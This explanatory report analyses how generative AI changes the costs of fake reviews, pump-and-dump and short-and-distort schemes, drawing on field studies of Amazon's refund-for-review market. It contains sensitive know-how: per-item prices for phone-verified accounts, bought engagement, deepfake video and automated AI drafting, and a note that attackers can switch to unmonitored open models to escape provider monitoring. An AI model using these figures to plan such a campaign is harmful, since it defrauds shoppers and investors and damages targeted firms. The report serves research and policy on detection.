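# How generative AI changes the economics of fake reviews, stock manipulation and false news

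## What a reputational attack is and what it costs the attacker

A fabricated reputational attack is false content that poses as independent testimony or news and aims to raise or lower the standing of a product, company, security or person. Examples are a hotel owner who praises the hotel under invented names and a trader who bets against a company and then spreads an invented story about its accounts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, has made the writing in such attacks very cheap. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) describes a sharp cut in the marginal cost of text, meaning the cost of one more item. But an attacker also needs accounts to post from, an audience, and a fair chance of escaping punishment.

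### Why strangers trade at all

Most online buyers cannot inspect what they are buying. Suppose a shopper values a pair of headphones at $30 and an unknown seller wants $20 in advance. An honest seller leaves the shopper $10 better off, and a dishonest one takes the $20 and sends nothing. If p is the share of honest sellers, the purchase makes sense only when 10p is greater than 20(1 − p), so more than two-thirds of sellers must be honest. Below that share, sensible shoppers don't buy, and honest sellers lose sales along with dishonest ones.

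Economists call this a problem of asymmetric information because the seller knows the quality and the buyer does not. A reputation system turns many people's reports into a signal that buyers or investors rely on, such as a star rating. If a good record raises the shopper's confidence in this seller from 60% to 90%, an expected loss of $2 becomes an expected gain of $7. Even a crude signal can work. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined eBay data from 1999 and found that traders left feedback more than half the time and that it was almost always positive, yet a trader's profile still predicted later performance.

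Investors are in much the same position. Few can audit a company, so they rely on news, analysts and other investors' posts. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considers microcap companies (those with a very small total share value) particularly vulnerable to manipulation because the public often has little information about them.

### Two directions and three forms

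A reputational attack either inflates the attacker's own standing (promotion) or damages someone else's (sabotage). In both cases, according to *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014), a reviewer with a material interest in the purchase poses as a disinterested customer. Readers can discount an advertisement because they know who is behind it, but a fake review hides this from them. In 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site exposed reviewers' identities and revealed that the books' own authors and publishers had written a number of the reviews. In a case of sabotage, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung $340,000 in 2013 for hiring two outside firms to post negative reviews of its rival HTC (Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas, 2016, *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility*).

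Paid reviews are the most familiar form of attack. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for customers willing to buy a product and praise it in return for compensation. The seller gets more than the text, because the review comes from a real customer's account and has a real purchase behind it.

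Stock promotion is usually a pump-and-dump, in which the attacker buys a thinly traded asset, pushes up its price with false claims, then sells to the people who believed them. According to the SEC's *Pump and Dump Schemes*, the price usually falls once the hype stops, and the remaining investors lose their money.

False news more often serves an attacker who wants the price to fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back at a lower price. In a short-and-distort campaign, the short seller then spreads false and disparaging rumours to push the price down, as defined in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ & SEC Bring Enforcement Actions Against Short Sellers* (2024). The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* describes a 2018 case in which a single false report alleged that the real estate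 company Farmland Partners had fabricated 310% of its previous year's earnings. The shares lost over 40% in a day. The people behind the report had taken short positions beforehand.

The forms overlap in some cases. The SEC's *Updated Investor Alert* describes attackers who spread bad rumours to buy the shares cheaply, without taking a short position.

### The attacker's sum

Whatever the form, the attacker faces the same calculation:

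profit = G(s·n) − n(t + a + r) − k·F

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | items posted | how many fake reviews, posts or articles the attacker puts out |
| s | survival share | the share of those items that stay up long enough to have an effect |
| t | text cost | what the attacker pays per item to write it |
| a | account cost | what the attacker pays per item to post it from an accepted identity |
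| r | reach cost | what the attacker pays per item to get it seen or counted |
| G | gain | what the surviving items, s·n of them, earn |
| k | chance of punishment | the probability that a court, regulator or platform penalises the attacker |
| F | penalty | what that punishment costs |

The attacker pays for every fake posted but earns only from those that survive. Posting n fakes costs n(t + a + r), so if a fraction s survives, each surviving fake costs (t + a + r)/s.

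Generative AI first changes t, the text cost per post. Musser (2023) models this change in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. A person who only checks a language model's drafts works α times faster, but only a share p of the drafts is usable, and each draft costs a small amount IC to generate. The text cost becomes (w/(αL) + IC)/p. Since IC is tiny beside wages, using the model is cheaper roughly whenever α exceeds 1/p. For example, if checking is five times as fast as writing, the model saves money when slightly more than one draft in five is usable.

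If nobody checks the drafts, t shrinks to IC. From reported pay at Russian propaganda outfits, Musser put a human-written post at 44 cents on average and an unchecked machine-written one at about a cent. How much an attacker saves overall is another matter, and Musser cautions that writing is only one stage of an operation, and that for some operations accounts and distribution may cost more. If accounts and reach together cost 10 cents an item, the fall from 44 cents to one cent cuts the total from 54 cents to 11, about 80%. If they cost $5, the total goes from $5.44 to $5.01, and the attacker has saved 8%. (The 10 cents and the $5 are round numbers for illustration, not market prices.)

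AI-generated text can also raise s, the share of fakes that survive. Human propagandists often paste the same wording repeatedly, which helps investigators spot them. Musser notes that language models do this less, an improvement in quality that the cost comparison leaves out. It could be worth more than the saving on wages. In the $5 case, with half the fakes surviving, each survivor costs $10.88. Near-free text lowers that to $10.02, while raising survival from 50% to 60% and keeping the old text cost lowers it to $9.07. Platforms are working to reduce s, and they have AI too. Yelp, the review site, reported that its automated systems filtered out nearly half a million reviews that looked machine-written in 2025.

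Account cost depends heavily on the platform's rules. In the period that Mayzlin and colleagues studied, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night there through the site in the previous six months. A booking costs money, which raises a, and leaves a credit card record, which raises k. Many shopping sites apply a softer version of the rule by labelling a review a "verified purchase" if the reviewer's account bought the product through the platform. Lappas and colleagues point out that the label makes it more expensive to attack a rival's product than to promote one's own. Sellers who buy their own products get most of the money back, whereas a saboteur pays the full price to a rival. Purchase rules also shut out honest reviewers, such as guests who paid cash or stayed in a room that someone else booked.

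The hardest number to estimate is s, the share of fake reviews that survive moderation. Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025. Its software recommended about 70% of them and set 17% aside as not recommended, and its staff removed 11%. These shares cover all reviews, and nobody knows how many were fake, so s can't be calculated from them. Trustpilot, another large review site, reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, according to Lerman and colleagues. Lappas and colleagues cite estimates that 15% to 30% of reviews on review platforms in general are fake. If 15 in every 100 reviews submitted to Trustpilot were fake and the site caught six, then nine got through and s is 60%. If 30 were fake, s is 80%. Both results assume that all six removed reviews were fake, but some will have been genuine reviews flagged by mistake.

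### How many fakes move a rating

The gain G rarely rises smoothly with each extra fake. Shoppers filter and sort by rating, so a small drop that crosses a threshold can matter more than a larger one that doesn't. Suppose a product has 50 reviews and a simple average of 4.5 stars. Eight one-star fakes would lower the average to 4.02, and a ninth would take it below 4.0, to 3.97.

Raising a product's average rating is much harder than lowering it. A product with 50 reviews averaging 4.0 needs 50 five-star fakes to reach 4.5. Lowering the average of 50 reviews from 4.5 to 4.0 takes about a sixth as many one-star fakes, because a one-star review is three points below the target average, while a five-star review is only half a point above its target.

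Lowering an average of A over N reviews to T takes N(A − T)/(T − 1) one-star fakes, and raising it from A to T takes N(T − A)/(5 − T) five-star fakes. Both numbers grow in proportion to N. A victim with 2,000 reviews averaging 4.5 falls below 4.0 only after 334 one-star fakes. At the $10.88 per surviving fake worked out above, the attack costs $98 against the small victim and $3,634 against the large one. With near-free text, it costs $90 and $3,347. The large business's genuine reviews protect it far more than the expense of writing fakes did. When a business has no history, there are no genuine reviews to protect its market from fake praise. In 2015 an Italian magazine invented a restaurant and used only fake reviews to get it to the top of TripAdvisor's ranking for its area.

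This arithmetic is only an illustration, because many platforms do not use a plain average. Amazon gives more weight to recent reviews and to verified purchases. Yelp leaves reviews that its software rates as less reliable out of the star rating, according to its 2024 report. Giving verified purchases more weight reduces the effect of a fake review from an account that bought nothing. But an attacker's reviews are always new, so where recent reviews count for more, 2,000 old reviews may protect a business less than the arithmetic suggests.

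Attackers may still choose promotion despite the six-to-one advantage of sabotage, because a saboteur has to pull down every higher-ranked rival one at a time, while a promoter can lift a single listing past all of them. Lappas and colleagues simulated both strategies on data from 4,709 hotels, using travel sites' ranking method, and found that either could be up to 40% more effective than the other, depending on the setting. In some markets, 50 fake reviews were enough for a hotel to overtake any competitor in visibility.

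### The price of getting caught

The last term, k·F, can be much larger than the others. The law firm KJK, in *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), puts the maximum civil penalty under the US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews at $53,088 per violation, so F grows with n. An attacker who expects half the fakes to survive must post 18 to end up with nine. If a court treated every post as a violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be $955,584. If the attack would otherwise gain $2,000 after posting costs, it loses money on average once the chance of that penalty exceeds about one in 480.

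So the deterrent depends on k, and k is often small. Austin Moss, an accounting researcher at the University of Colorado who co-wrote a study of fake financial news, says the people who write it face "really no or very little reputational cost" because they hide behind anonymous profiles. Mitts (2020) similarly argues in *Short and Distort* that manipulators who attack listed companies under pseudonyms can switch identities and so never answer for the last attack. Cheap text does not change F. It might lower k a little, since an attacker who hires no writers has fewer accomplices who could talk, though the fake-review trade that He and colleagues studied would still need people with accounts to make purchases.

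### What the evidence has to settle

The changes in cost still need to be measured, including how far t has fallen and whether a and r have moved as well. Detection also needs to be measured, both as s in the formula and as the false positives that platforms accept to keep s low.

The third is robustness, or how well a reputation system still guides people once it contains fakes. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Misinformation leads buyers to worse products. Mistrust is when buyers or investors discount all reports, including true ones, because they know some are fake. It can affect a market even if nobody there has bought a review.

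Attackers do not publish their financial accounts, so researchers have to estimate these quantities indirectly. An event study compares an asset's price or volume around a dated event, such as the appearance of a false article, with what researchers would have expected without it. A natural experiment uses an outside change, such as a policy shift or a price cut, to separate cause from coincidence. In March 2020, for example, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, which let He and colleagues compare sellers who happened to buy fake reviews around then with sellers who bought them at other times. Lerman and colleagues compare unverified and verified Trustpilot reviews in the days around each date on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Trustpilot had already removed the reviews it caught, so the only fakes in their data are those it missed.

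## Price data: text, video, accounts and distribution

The 44-cent average for a human-written post depends on the writer's hourly wage, w, and hourly output, L. Employers of paid trolls rarely publish either number, so Musser, who presented the 2023 model as a first attempt, estimated both from press reports on Russian operations. Job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 for the Internet Research Agency, a propaganda company in St Petersburg, offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a Russian reporter who applied for work at a similar organisation was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, with a quota of 200 comments a shift. Output ranged from about five posts an hour for staff managing Twitter accounts to 25 for commenters. Musser drew wages and output at random from these ranges, which allow a cost per post of anywhere from 6 cents to $1.91.

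### What a reviewer adds to the cost of AI text

When a person checks a language model's drafts, each usable post costs (w/(αL) + IC)/u, where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, IC is the inference cost (the price of generating one draft) and u is the share of drafts that are usable, which Musser calls p. Suppose the wage is $3, a person writes ten posts an hour, checking is five times as fast as writing, half the drafts are usable and the inference cost is one cent. A human-written post then costs $3/10, or 30 cents. Checking a draft costs $3/50, or 6 cents, and generating it adds a cent. Each usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs 14 cents, a little less than half the cost of a human-written one.

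The two costs are equal when the usable share of drafts is u = 1/α + IC·L/w, which is 23% in this example. Below that share, paying a writer costs less. Across 10,000 random draws of the other quantities, Musser found an average break-even share of about 25%, with 95% of the draws between 12% and 51%. If three-quarters of drafts are usable, the attacker saves about two-thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts. With the most reliable models, the attacker saves up to 70%.

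The weakest input is α. Musser had no measurements of people checking propaganda, so its range of 2 to 10 comes mostly from studies of programmers accepting or rejecting suggested code. That range causes most of the uncertainty in the break-even point. The inference cost hardly affects the results.

Musser estimates only the cost of content, for state propagandists who post millions of times. At 44 cents each, 50 fake reviews would cost a seller about $22 to write, so even free text would save very little money.

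### Text at 2026 prices

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens for a short post. The most expensive model in the 2023 calculation was GPT-4, which OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists at $60 per million output tokens, or about a quarter of a cent per post. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was charging 50 cents per million for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the same price for a rival small model. Both models are more capable than GPT-4, at 1/120 of its price per token. A million 40-token posts would cost $20 at that price, compared with $2,400 at the GPT-4 price and about $440,000 at Musser's average for human writers.

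Some of the price drop is very recent. A 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, reports that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell in late July from $6.00 to $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs less than half of that.

None of this matters much to an attacker who keeps a human reviewer. At the new price, a usable post in the worked example costs 12 cents instead of 14. Nearly all of the 12 cents is the reviewer's wage, which would still be 6 cents per post if every draft were usable.

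Removing the person who reviews the model's output changes the cost far more. In 2023, Musser thought full automation was unlikely for most campaigns, but workable where the quality of individual posts didn't matter. Models have improved a lot since then, and companies now sell them for work that doesn't need a person at each step. Anthropic, for example, suggests having a more intelligent model plan a job and hand the parts to many copies of Haiku 5.5 running in parallel.

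A rough estimate shows how little an AI reviewer would cost. Assume that the small model reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and produces 500 tokens, counting its hidden reasoning, for each draft. Assume too that a stronger model, at OpenAI's price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, reads 500 tokens and writes 50 to check it. Each draft then costs about 0.19 cents. If half the drafts pass, a usable post costs 0.37 cents, and if only one in ten passes it costs under 2 cents. With the human reviewer of the earlier example, a pass rate of one in ten would push the cost to 60 cents, twice what a writer charges. So without human wages the break-even point almost disappears, and an unreliable model is still cheap to use. (The token counts are assumptions, and the estimate leaves open whether an AI reviewer picks posts that work as well on readers.)

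AI companies could try to raise the cost again by watching for misuse and closing accounts. Musser modelled this too, assuming that each closure uses up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth about $6.84 on average. If the company catches fewer than one output in a thousand, monitoring has little effect on the propagandist. If it catches one in ten, the incentive to use the model disappears. But the propagandist can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run without monitoring. Suppose the monitored model produces usable posts 75% of the time and the open one 70%. Then monitoring can add at most $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, about 7 cents a post, because beyond that the propagandist would switch to the open model.

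Most of those 7 cents pay for extra reviewing time, because a person has to read and reject more drafts from a slightly worse model. If no one reviews the drafts, switching models costs almost nothing. Monitoring may still catch careless attackers and produce evidence for investigators, but it probably can't raise the price of text back to its old level.

### Images, voices and video

Images and audio are also cheap, though not as cheap as text. In August 2026 Google charged between 3.4 and 15 cents per generated image, depending on the model and resolution. Its synthetic speech cost $20 per million audio tokens, or 3 cents a minute at 25 tokens a second. Imitating a particular person's voice takes a different kind of service, and off-the-shelf voice cloning costs under $10 a month, according to a Biometric Update report on a study by the security company Group-IB.

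Video costs more than text. Google charged about 10 cents a second, or $6 a minute. OpenAI listed its Sora 2 models at 10 to 70 cents a second, so a minute at the highest quality cost $42. The Sora prices are now historical, because OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for developers' access.

Criminal sellers charge much more than this. Kaspersky's *A spike in demand* (2023) reported prices of $300 to $20,000 per minute for made-to-order fake video on darknet marketplaces. In September, Kaspersky (2025), which sells security products against such threats, found advertisements for fake video from $50 and fake voice messages from $30, some of it generated in real time. Kaspersky's headline claim was that prices had fallen 400-fold.

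That figure compares the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The starting price fell sixfold, from $300 to $50. Even that is approximate, because the old prices were per minute and the new ones are per video or message, and sellers may not be able to deliver what they advertise. Darknet sellers can probably charge $50 when Google charges $6 a minute because their buyers want to impersonate real people, for example in a fake announcement by a chief executive, and mainstream companies restrict that.

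### What an account costs

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number to confirm that a person is opening the account. Suppliers with thousands of SIM cards sell these confirmations. For *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records the daily price of a confirmation for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

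COTSI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers found 17 suppliers, ranked them by web traffic and looked closely at the top ten. The index includes only suppliers with public prices and stock and confirmations of comparable quality. Each average gives more weight to suppliers with more confirmations in stock. The index therefore measures what is on offer. Nobody outside the trade knows what buyers pay or how much stock sells. The researchers put the typical price at around 50 cents. The averages below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and cover the year to July 2025.

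| Where the phone number is registered | Average price | Platform (average over all countries) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |
| UK | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| US | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The price of a phone number depends on the combination of country and platform. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, an American number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly and called X quite lax by comparison. Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the paper for the journal *Science*, told Reuters that its method of measuring the cost was sound.

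Buying a confirmation also doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge team tested confirmations it had bought, its attempts to open American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. If buyers pay for failures too, a 26-cent confirmation costs about $1.24 per account opened with the first supplier and 29 cents with the second. Platforms can also close the account afterwards. WhatsApp told Reuters that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals besides the phone number.

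### Whether SIM rules work as a defence

A Japanese confirmation costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one and 19 times as much as an American one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, and they argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation.

Japan and Australia have both expensive SIM cards and identity checks, so the comparison can't separate the two causes, but the price of the card may be the smaller one. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, points out that one SIM card can serve for hundreds of platforms. If a card cost $5 more and its owner sold 100 confirmations from it, each would need to cost only 5 cents more. The average confirmation costs $4.67 more in Japan than in the United States. Identity checks, which make it hard to collect thousands of cards, look like a better explanation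 for a gap of that size.

A bigger difficulty for any one government is that attackers can buy phone numbers from abroad. The researchers looked at prices for eight social media platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a confirmation rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show their phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on American politics, and few readers will know where it was registered. A strict national rule therefore helps most on services where users can see where an account comes from. It does little for an online shop that accepts reviews from accounts registered anywhere, since the attacker will buy in the cheapest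 country. The team suggests that platforms label each account's country of origin, as X has begun to do, but notes that many sellers offer ways around such labels.

Russia banned third-party account registration, and by September 2025 suppliers had stopped selling Russian numbers, though those based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms (banks of SIM cards). British confirmations averaged 10 cents over the study year, and the Cambridge team says the index can track the law's effects once the law is in force. CyberScoop reported that a police operation in Latvia in October 2025 seized hundreds of thousands of SIM cards from a network that Europol had linked to more than 49 million accounts.

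The effect of higher prices depends on how many accounts an attack needs. Eighteen confirmations, enough for nine reviews if half survive, cost $1.44 at the Russian price and $89 at the Japanese one. A restaurant owner who wants to hurt a competitor may well pay $89. For a network of 100,000 accounts, the cost rises from $8,000 to $493,000, and a campaign on that scale has to earn a great deal to cover it.

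### Bought engagement and adverts

Some attackers also pay for reach. They can buy engagement, such as views and likes from fake accounts, to make a post look popular, or buy adverts that show it to real people.

Fake engagement is cheap to buy. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, collected the prices that two websites advertised for it on five social media platforms in August 2026 (*Fake engagement*, 2026).

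| Price per 1,000 | Cheapest platform | Dearest platform |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 (TikTok) | $6.70 (YouTube) |
| Likes | about $10 | about $25 |
| Followers or subscribers | $14 | $78 (YouTube) |
| Shares | $17 (YouTube) | $68 (TikTok) |
| Positive comments | $93 (YouTube) | $287 (Facebook) |

Comment prices give a rough check on how much cheap text matters in practice, because a comment, unlike a like, requires writing as well as an account. The Surfshark figures put a comment at 9 to 29 cents, thousands of times what it costs to generate the words with a small model. Something other than writing must keep the price that high, whether it is the accounts, the platforms' controls or the sellers' margin.

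An older survey is consistent with this but doesn't show whether prices have changed. COTSI's *Methodology* quotes a 2022–23 study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like in that study, compared with about ten times as much in the Surfshark data. Cheaper text would explain the smaller gap. But views and likes also cost more than ten times as much in the Surfshark survey as in the NATO one, which suggests that the two surveys sampled quite different sellers.

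Bought views do not bring readers, though they may help a post if a platform's ranking software counts them as interest. A false story about a company moves its share price only if investors see it, and an attacker who wants to be sure of that pays for adverts. The price used below, $10 per 1,000 views by real people, is a round assumption, and the true price varies widely with the audience.

### Three attacks before and after

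We can use prices for text, accounts and reach to calculate the cost of a surviving fake, (t + a + r)/s, for three attacks. A dagger (†) marks each assumed number.

| | Unverified post | Verified-purchase review | False news story with adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cost before AI | $0.44 | $0.44† | $100† |
| Text cost after | $0.01 | $0.01† | $0.01† |
| Account cost | $0.26 | $12† | $50† |
| Reach cost | $0† | $0† | $1,000† |
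| Survival share | 50%† | 50%† | 50%† |
| **Cost per surviving item before** | **$1.40** | **$24.88** | **$2,300** |
| **Cost per surviving item after** | **$0.54** | **$24.02** | **$2,100** |
| Change | −61% | −3% | −9% |
| Survival share that would restore the old cost | 19% | 48% | 46% |

The estimate for the unverified post uses the average cost of human writing and the rough inference cost from Musser's model, along with the average American price for a confirmation. One cent is a high estimate for AI text in 2026, but a lower figure changes little, since each surviving post would still cost 52 cents if the text were free. An attacker who keeps a human reviewer saves only about two-thirds on the writing and pays around 81 cents per surviving post.

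Suppose a seller refunds a customer the full price of a $25 product in exchange for a positive verified-purchase review, a fairly common arrangement on Amazon. The sale offsets the refund, so the seller's cost before writing is $12, assuming $8 for the goods and delivery and $4 for the platform's fee. Even if the review took five times as long to write as Musser's short post, and so cost $2.20, AI would cut the total by only 15%. In practice the customer often writes the review, so the seller may save nothing. A saboteur who buys from a rival pays the whole $25 and would save about 2%.

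The assumed costs of the false news story are $100 for a writer, $50 for a website and page to publish it from, and the price of 100,000 advert views. Adverts make up most of the cost, and AI doesn't change their price. AI saves more if the attacker also wants a one-minute fake clip. At Kaspersky's starting prices of $300 in 2023 and $50 in 2025, the cost per surviving story falls from $2,900 to $2,200, or 24%. Someone who would once have paid $20,000 for the clip saves about 95%, provided the $50 version is good enough, which is doubtful.

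The ledger holds account and reach costs constant because no comparable price series goes back far enough. COTSI began publishing in July 2024, well after capable language models had spread, so it misses any change AI had already made to account prices. The ledger also leaves out fines and the chance of getting caught.

Account prices can reverse the result for the unverified post. If the account needs a Japanese number at $4.93 instead of an American one, AI text cuts the cost of the post by only 8%, from $10.74 to $9.88. The saving is much larger when one account can post many times. If each 26-cent account lasts for ten posts, the cost per surviving post falls by 92%, from 93 cents to about 7. On most review sites an account can review a given product only once, but a social media account can praise the same share every day. The Cambridge team cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that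 used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At these prices, AI has cut costs most for repeated posting from accounts that last, which suits stock promotion better than product reviews.

Platforms can raise the attacker's cost again by removing more fakes. To bring the cost of an unverified post back to $1.40, a platform would have to cut the share of fakes that survive from 50% to 19%, or to about 4% where each account posts ten times. For verified-purchase reviews, a cut from 50% to 48% would be enough.

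## Field studies of paid fake reviews before generative AI

The estimates above put writing at a small share of the cost of a verified-purchase review, but they rested on assumed prices. Before language models could write a passable review, economists had measured this market on Amazon, and others had measured fake reviews on Yelp and hotel sites. People wrote those fakes by hand, so the studies show what an attack cost and earned when writing the text still cost money.

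### The refund-for-review market on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) reports the full results of a study conducted in Amazon sellers' private Facebook groups. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) includes the study with its appendices.

From late March to October 2020, the team checked the top 30 groups in Facebook's search results every day. On average, 23 of them traded in fake reviews. A typical group had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

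That makes about 368,000 memberships, but many people join several groups. Reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to six on average. If they were typical, the groups had around 60,000 different members. Three-quarters of the interviewees had found the trade through targeted adverts on Facebook.

To find products whose sellers were buying reviews, research assistants picked posts from the groups every week between October 2019 and June 2020, regardless of the product, and matched each one to its Amazon listing. They recorded the seller's first and last posts about a product as the start and end of its campaign. The sample had about 1,500 products. The team collected these products' reviews daily and their sales rank twice a week. Sales rank is Amazon's ordering of products by recent sales, and a lower number means more sales. For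 comparison, the team also tracked 2,714 competing products that appeared on the same search pages.

Customers got the full price back through PayPal once they posted a five-star review. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Sellers accepted only customers in the United States whose Amazon accounts had a history of reviews. Unlike companies that openly give away products in return for honest reviews, these sellers paid only for five-star reviews, and the reviewers did not disclose the payment.

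The buyers were not mainly new or badly rated products. Their average rating was 4.4 stars when the team first saw them recruiting reviewers, against 4.2 for competitors, though some of the high ratings may have come from earlier campaigns that the team missed. Only 94 of the buyers were in their first month on Amazon. The median buyer had 45 reviews and had been on sale for five months, while the median competitor had 59 reviews and had been on sale for 15 months. Almost none of the buyers were well-known brands. Many had falling sales in the weeks before the campaign.

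### What one review cost the seller

The seller's cost of one fake review, as He and colleagues work it out, is

cost = M + P(x + f + c) + B

where M is what the product costs to make, P is its price, x is the sales tax rate (6.56% on average), f is PayPal's fee (2.9%), c is Amazon's commission (8% or 15% for almost all products) and B is any cash commission to the reviewer.

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make and falls in the 8% fee category, the seller refunds the customer $27.37, including tax and the PayPal fee, and receives $23 from Amazon. The seller loses $4.37 in cash plus the $15 spent making the product, so the review costs $19.37. The $12 assumed in the previous section for a $25 product that is cheaper to make left out tax and the PayPal fee, which would add about $2.40.

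The formula has no term for writing. Only B could be a payment for writing, and it averages about 94 cents across all the products in the sample, less than 5% of the total. Cheaper writing could remove B and very little else, because the seller still needs a real purchase to get the verified label, and no reviewer will buy a product for a stranger without getting the money back. The free product may be partly a wage for writing the text, and a reviewer who can produce the text in seconds might accept less, but the seller would still have to refund the purchase.

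By the same formula, sellers at a given price gain more from fake reviews when their product costs less to make. The seller of the $25 product earns $8 on each additional sale to a genuine customer, after Amazon's commission and the cost of making the product, so one fake review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would earn only $3 per sale and would need 8.1 sales. If it cost $10, 1.1 would be enough. Of two products sold at the same price, the one that costs less to make is usually worse, so sellers of worse products usually have the stronger reason to buy reviews.

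### What happened to ratings and sales

Weekly average ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 after recruiting began, then returned to near the old level within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews a week nearly doubled in the raw data. A regression that controls for differences between products and between weeks puts the increases in the first two weeks lower, at 0.11 stars and 56%. The products also moved up about a third in Amazon's search results, and their sales rank improved by 23%.

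Sales rank improved by about 40% for products listed for four months or less with eight reviews or fewer, compared with 21% for the rest. The weekly ratings of these newer products did not rise, because 83% of them already had five stars.

Ratings and the rate of new reviews began to fall a week or two after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the average rating ended up lower than before the campaign. Sales also fell. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and among products that had been listed for under 60 days, more than a fifth of new reviews were one-star two months later.

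Ratings fell when sellers stopped buying fake reviews, and they fell most for new products. This is evidence in an old argument about whether fake reviews do any harm. In 2006 the economist Dellarocas published a model in which good sellers buy most of the fakes, so the fakes act as advertising and buyers end up better informed. A good new product might need a few fake reviews to get its first customers, after which genuine praise would take over. If that were the usual pattern, ratings would have held up after the buying stopped.

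Any jump in sales might bring in more unhappy customers, whether or not fake reviews caused it. To test this, He and colleagues trained a text classifier on 5,000 one-star reviews from before the campaigns and 5,000 from after. The later reviews more often used words like "broke" and "waste money". But in the version they describe in detail, the classifier told the two sets apart only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording is therefore fairly weak evidence, and the size of the rise in one-star reviews is better evidence.

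### How Amazon's purge isolated the effect on sales

None of this proves that the fakes caused the extra sales. Many sellers cut prices slightly or bought more adverts at the same time, and a seller may start buying reviews when demand is about to recover anyway. He and colleagues addressed this problem by using Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020, which sellers presumably didn't expect.

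An appendix to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's 2021 draft of *The Market for Fake Reviews* examines a two-week purge in which Amazon deleted reviews at many times its normal rate and without its usual delay. Amazon removed 3.2% of the 230,000 reviews on the products in the sample. The deletions affected 41% of the products but only 3.2% of the reviewers, and most of those reviewers lost every review the researchers could see. Amazon therefore seems to have targeted particular reviewers rather than particular products. The paper's method requires this, because if Amazon had targeted the worst products, their sales might have dropped for reasons other than the deletions.

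Some sellers began recruiting reviewers between two weeks before the midpoint of the purge and one week after it. They had tried to buy fake reviews like everyone else in the sample, but got almost no increase in reviews. Their 78 products became the control group. The sellers of the other 1,412 products had recruited at other times. The team then matched the two groups on product age, rating and number of reviews, which left 48 control products and 987 of the others.

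The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after it started recruiting. Say both groups begin with a sales rank of 100. The unlucky products drifted to about 122, meaning that their sales kept falling. The lucky ones improved to about 84. Since 84 is 31% below 122, the estimated effect of the fake reviews is a 31% better sales rank. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown only 16%, because it would have ignored the decline that the fakes prevented. (The 2021 draft gives the effect as 45.5%. The underlying estimate is identical, and the later figure is the correct conversion into a percentage.)

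Two checks support the 31% estimate. Prices, coupons and adverts changed no differently in the two groups, and the effect disappeared when the team pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later. But the control group had only 48 products, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 14% to 45%. The other products had also begun to pull ahead in the two weeks before their first recorded post, probably because some campaigns started before the assistants noticed them, which would make the estimate too low.

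The pandemic also began in March 2020, and shopping habits changed very quickly. The calculation removes shocks that affected all products equally in a given week, but not one that affected, say, humidifiers more than phone cases. The test using a date in mid-April, when shopping was just as abnormal, showed no effect, which is somewhat reassuring.

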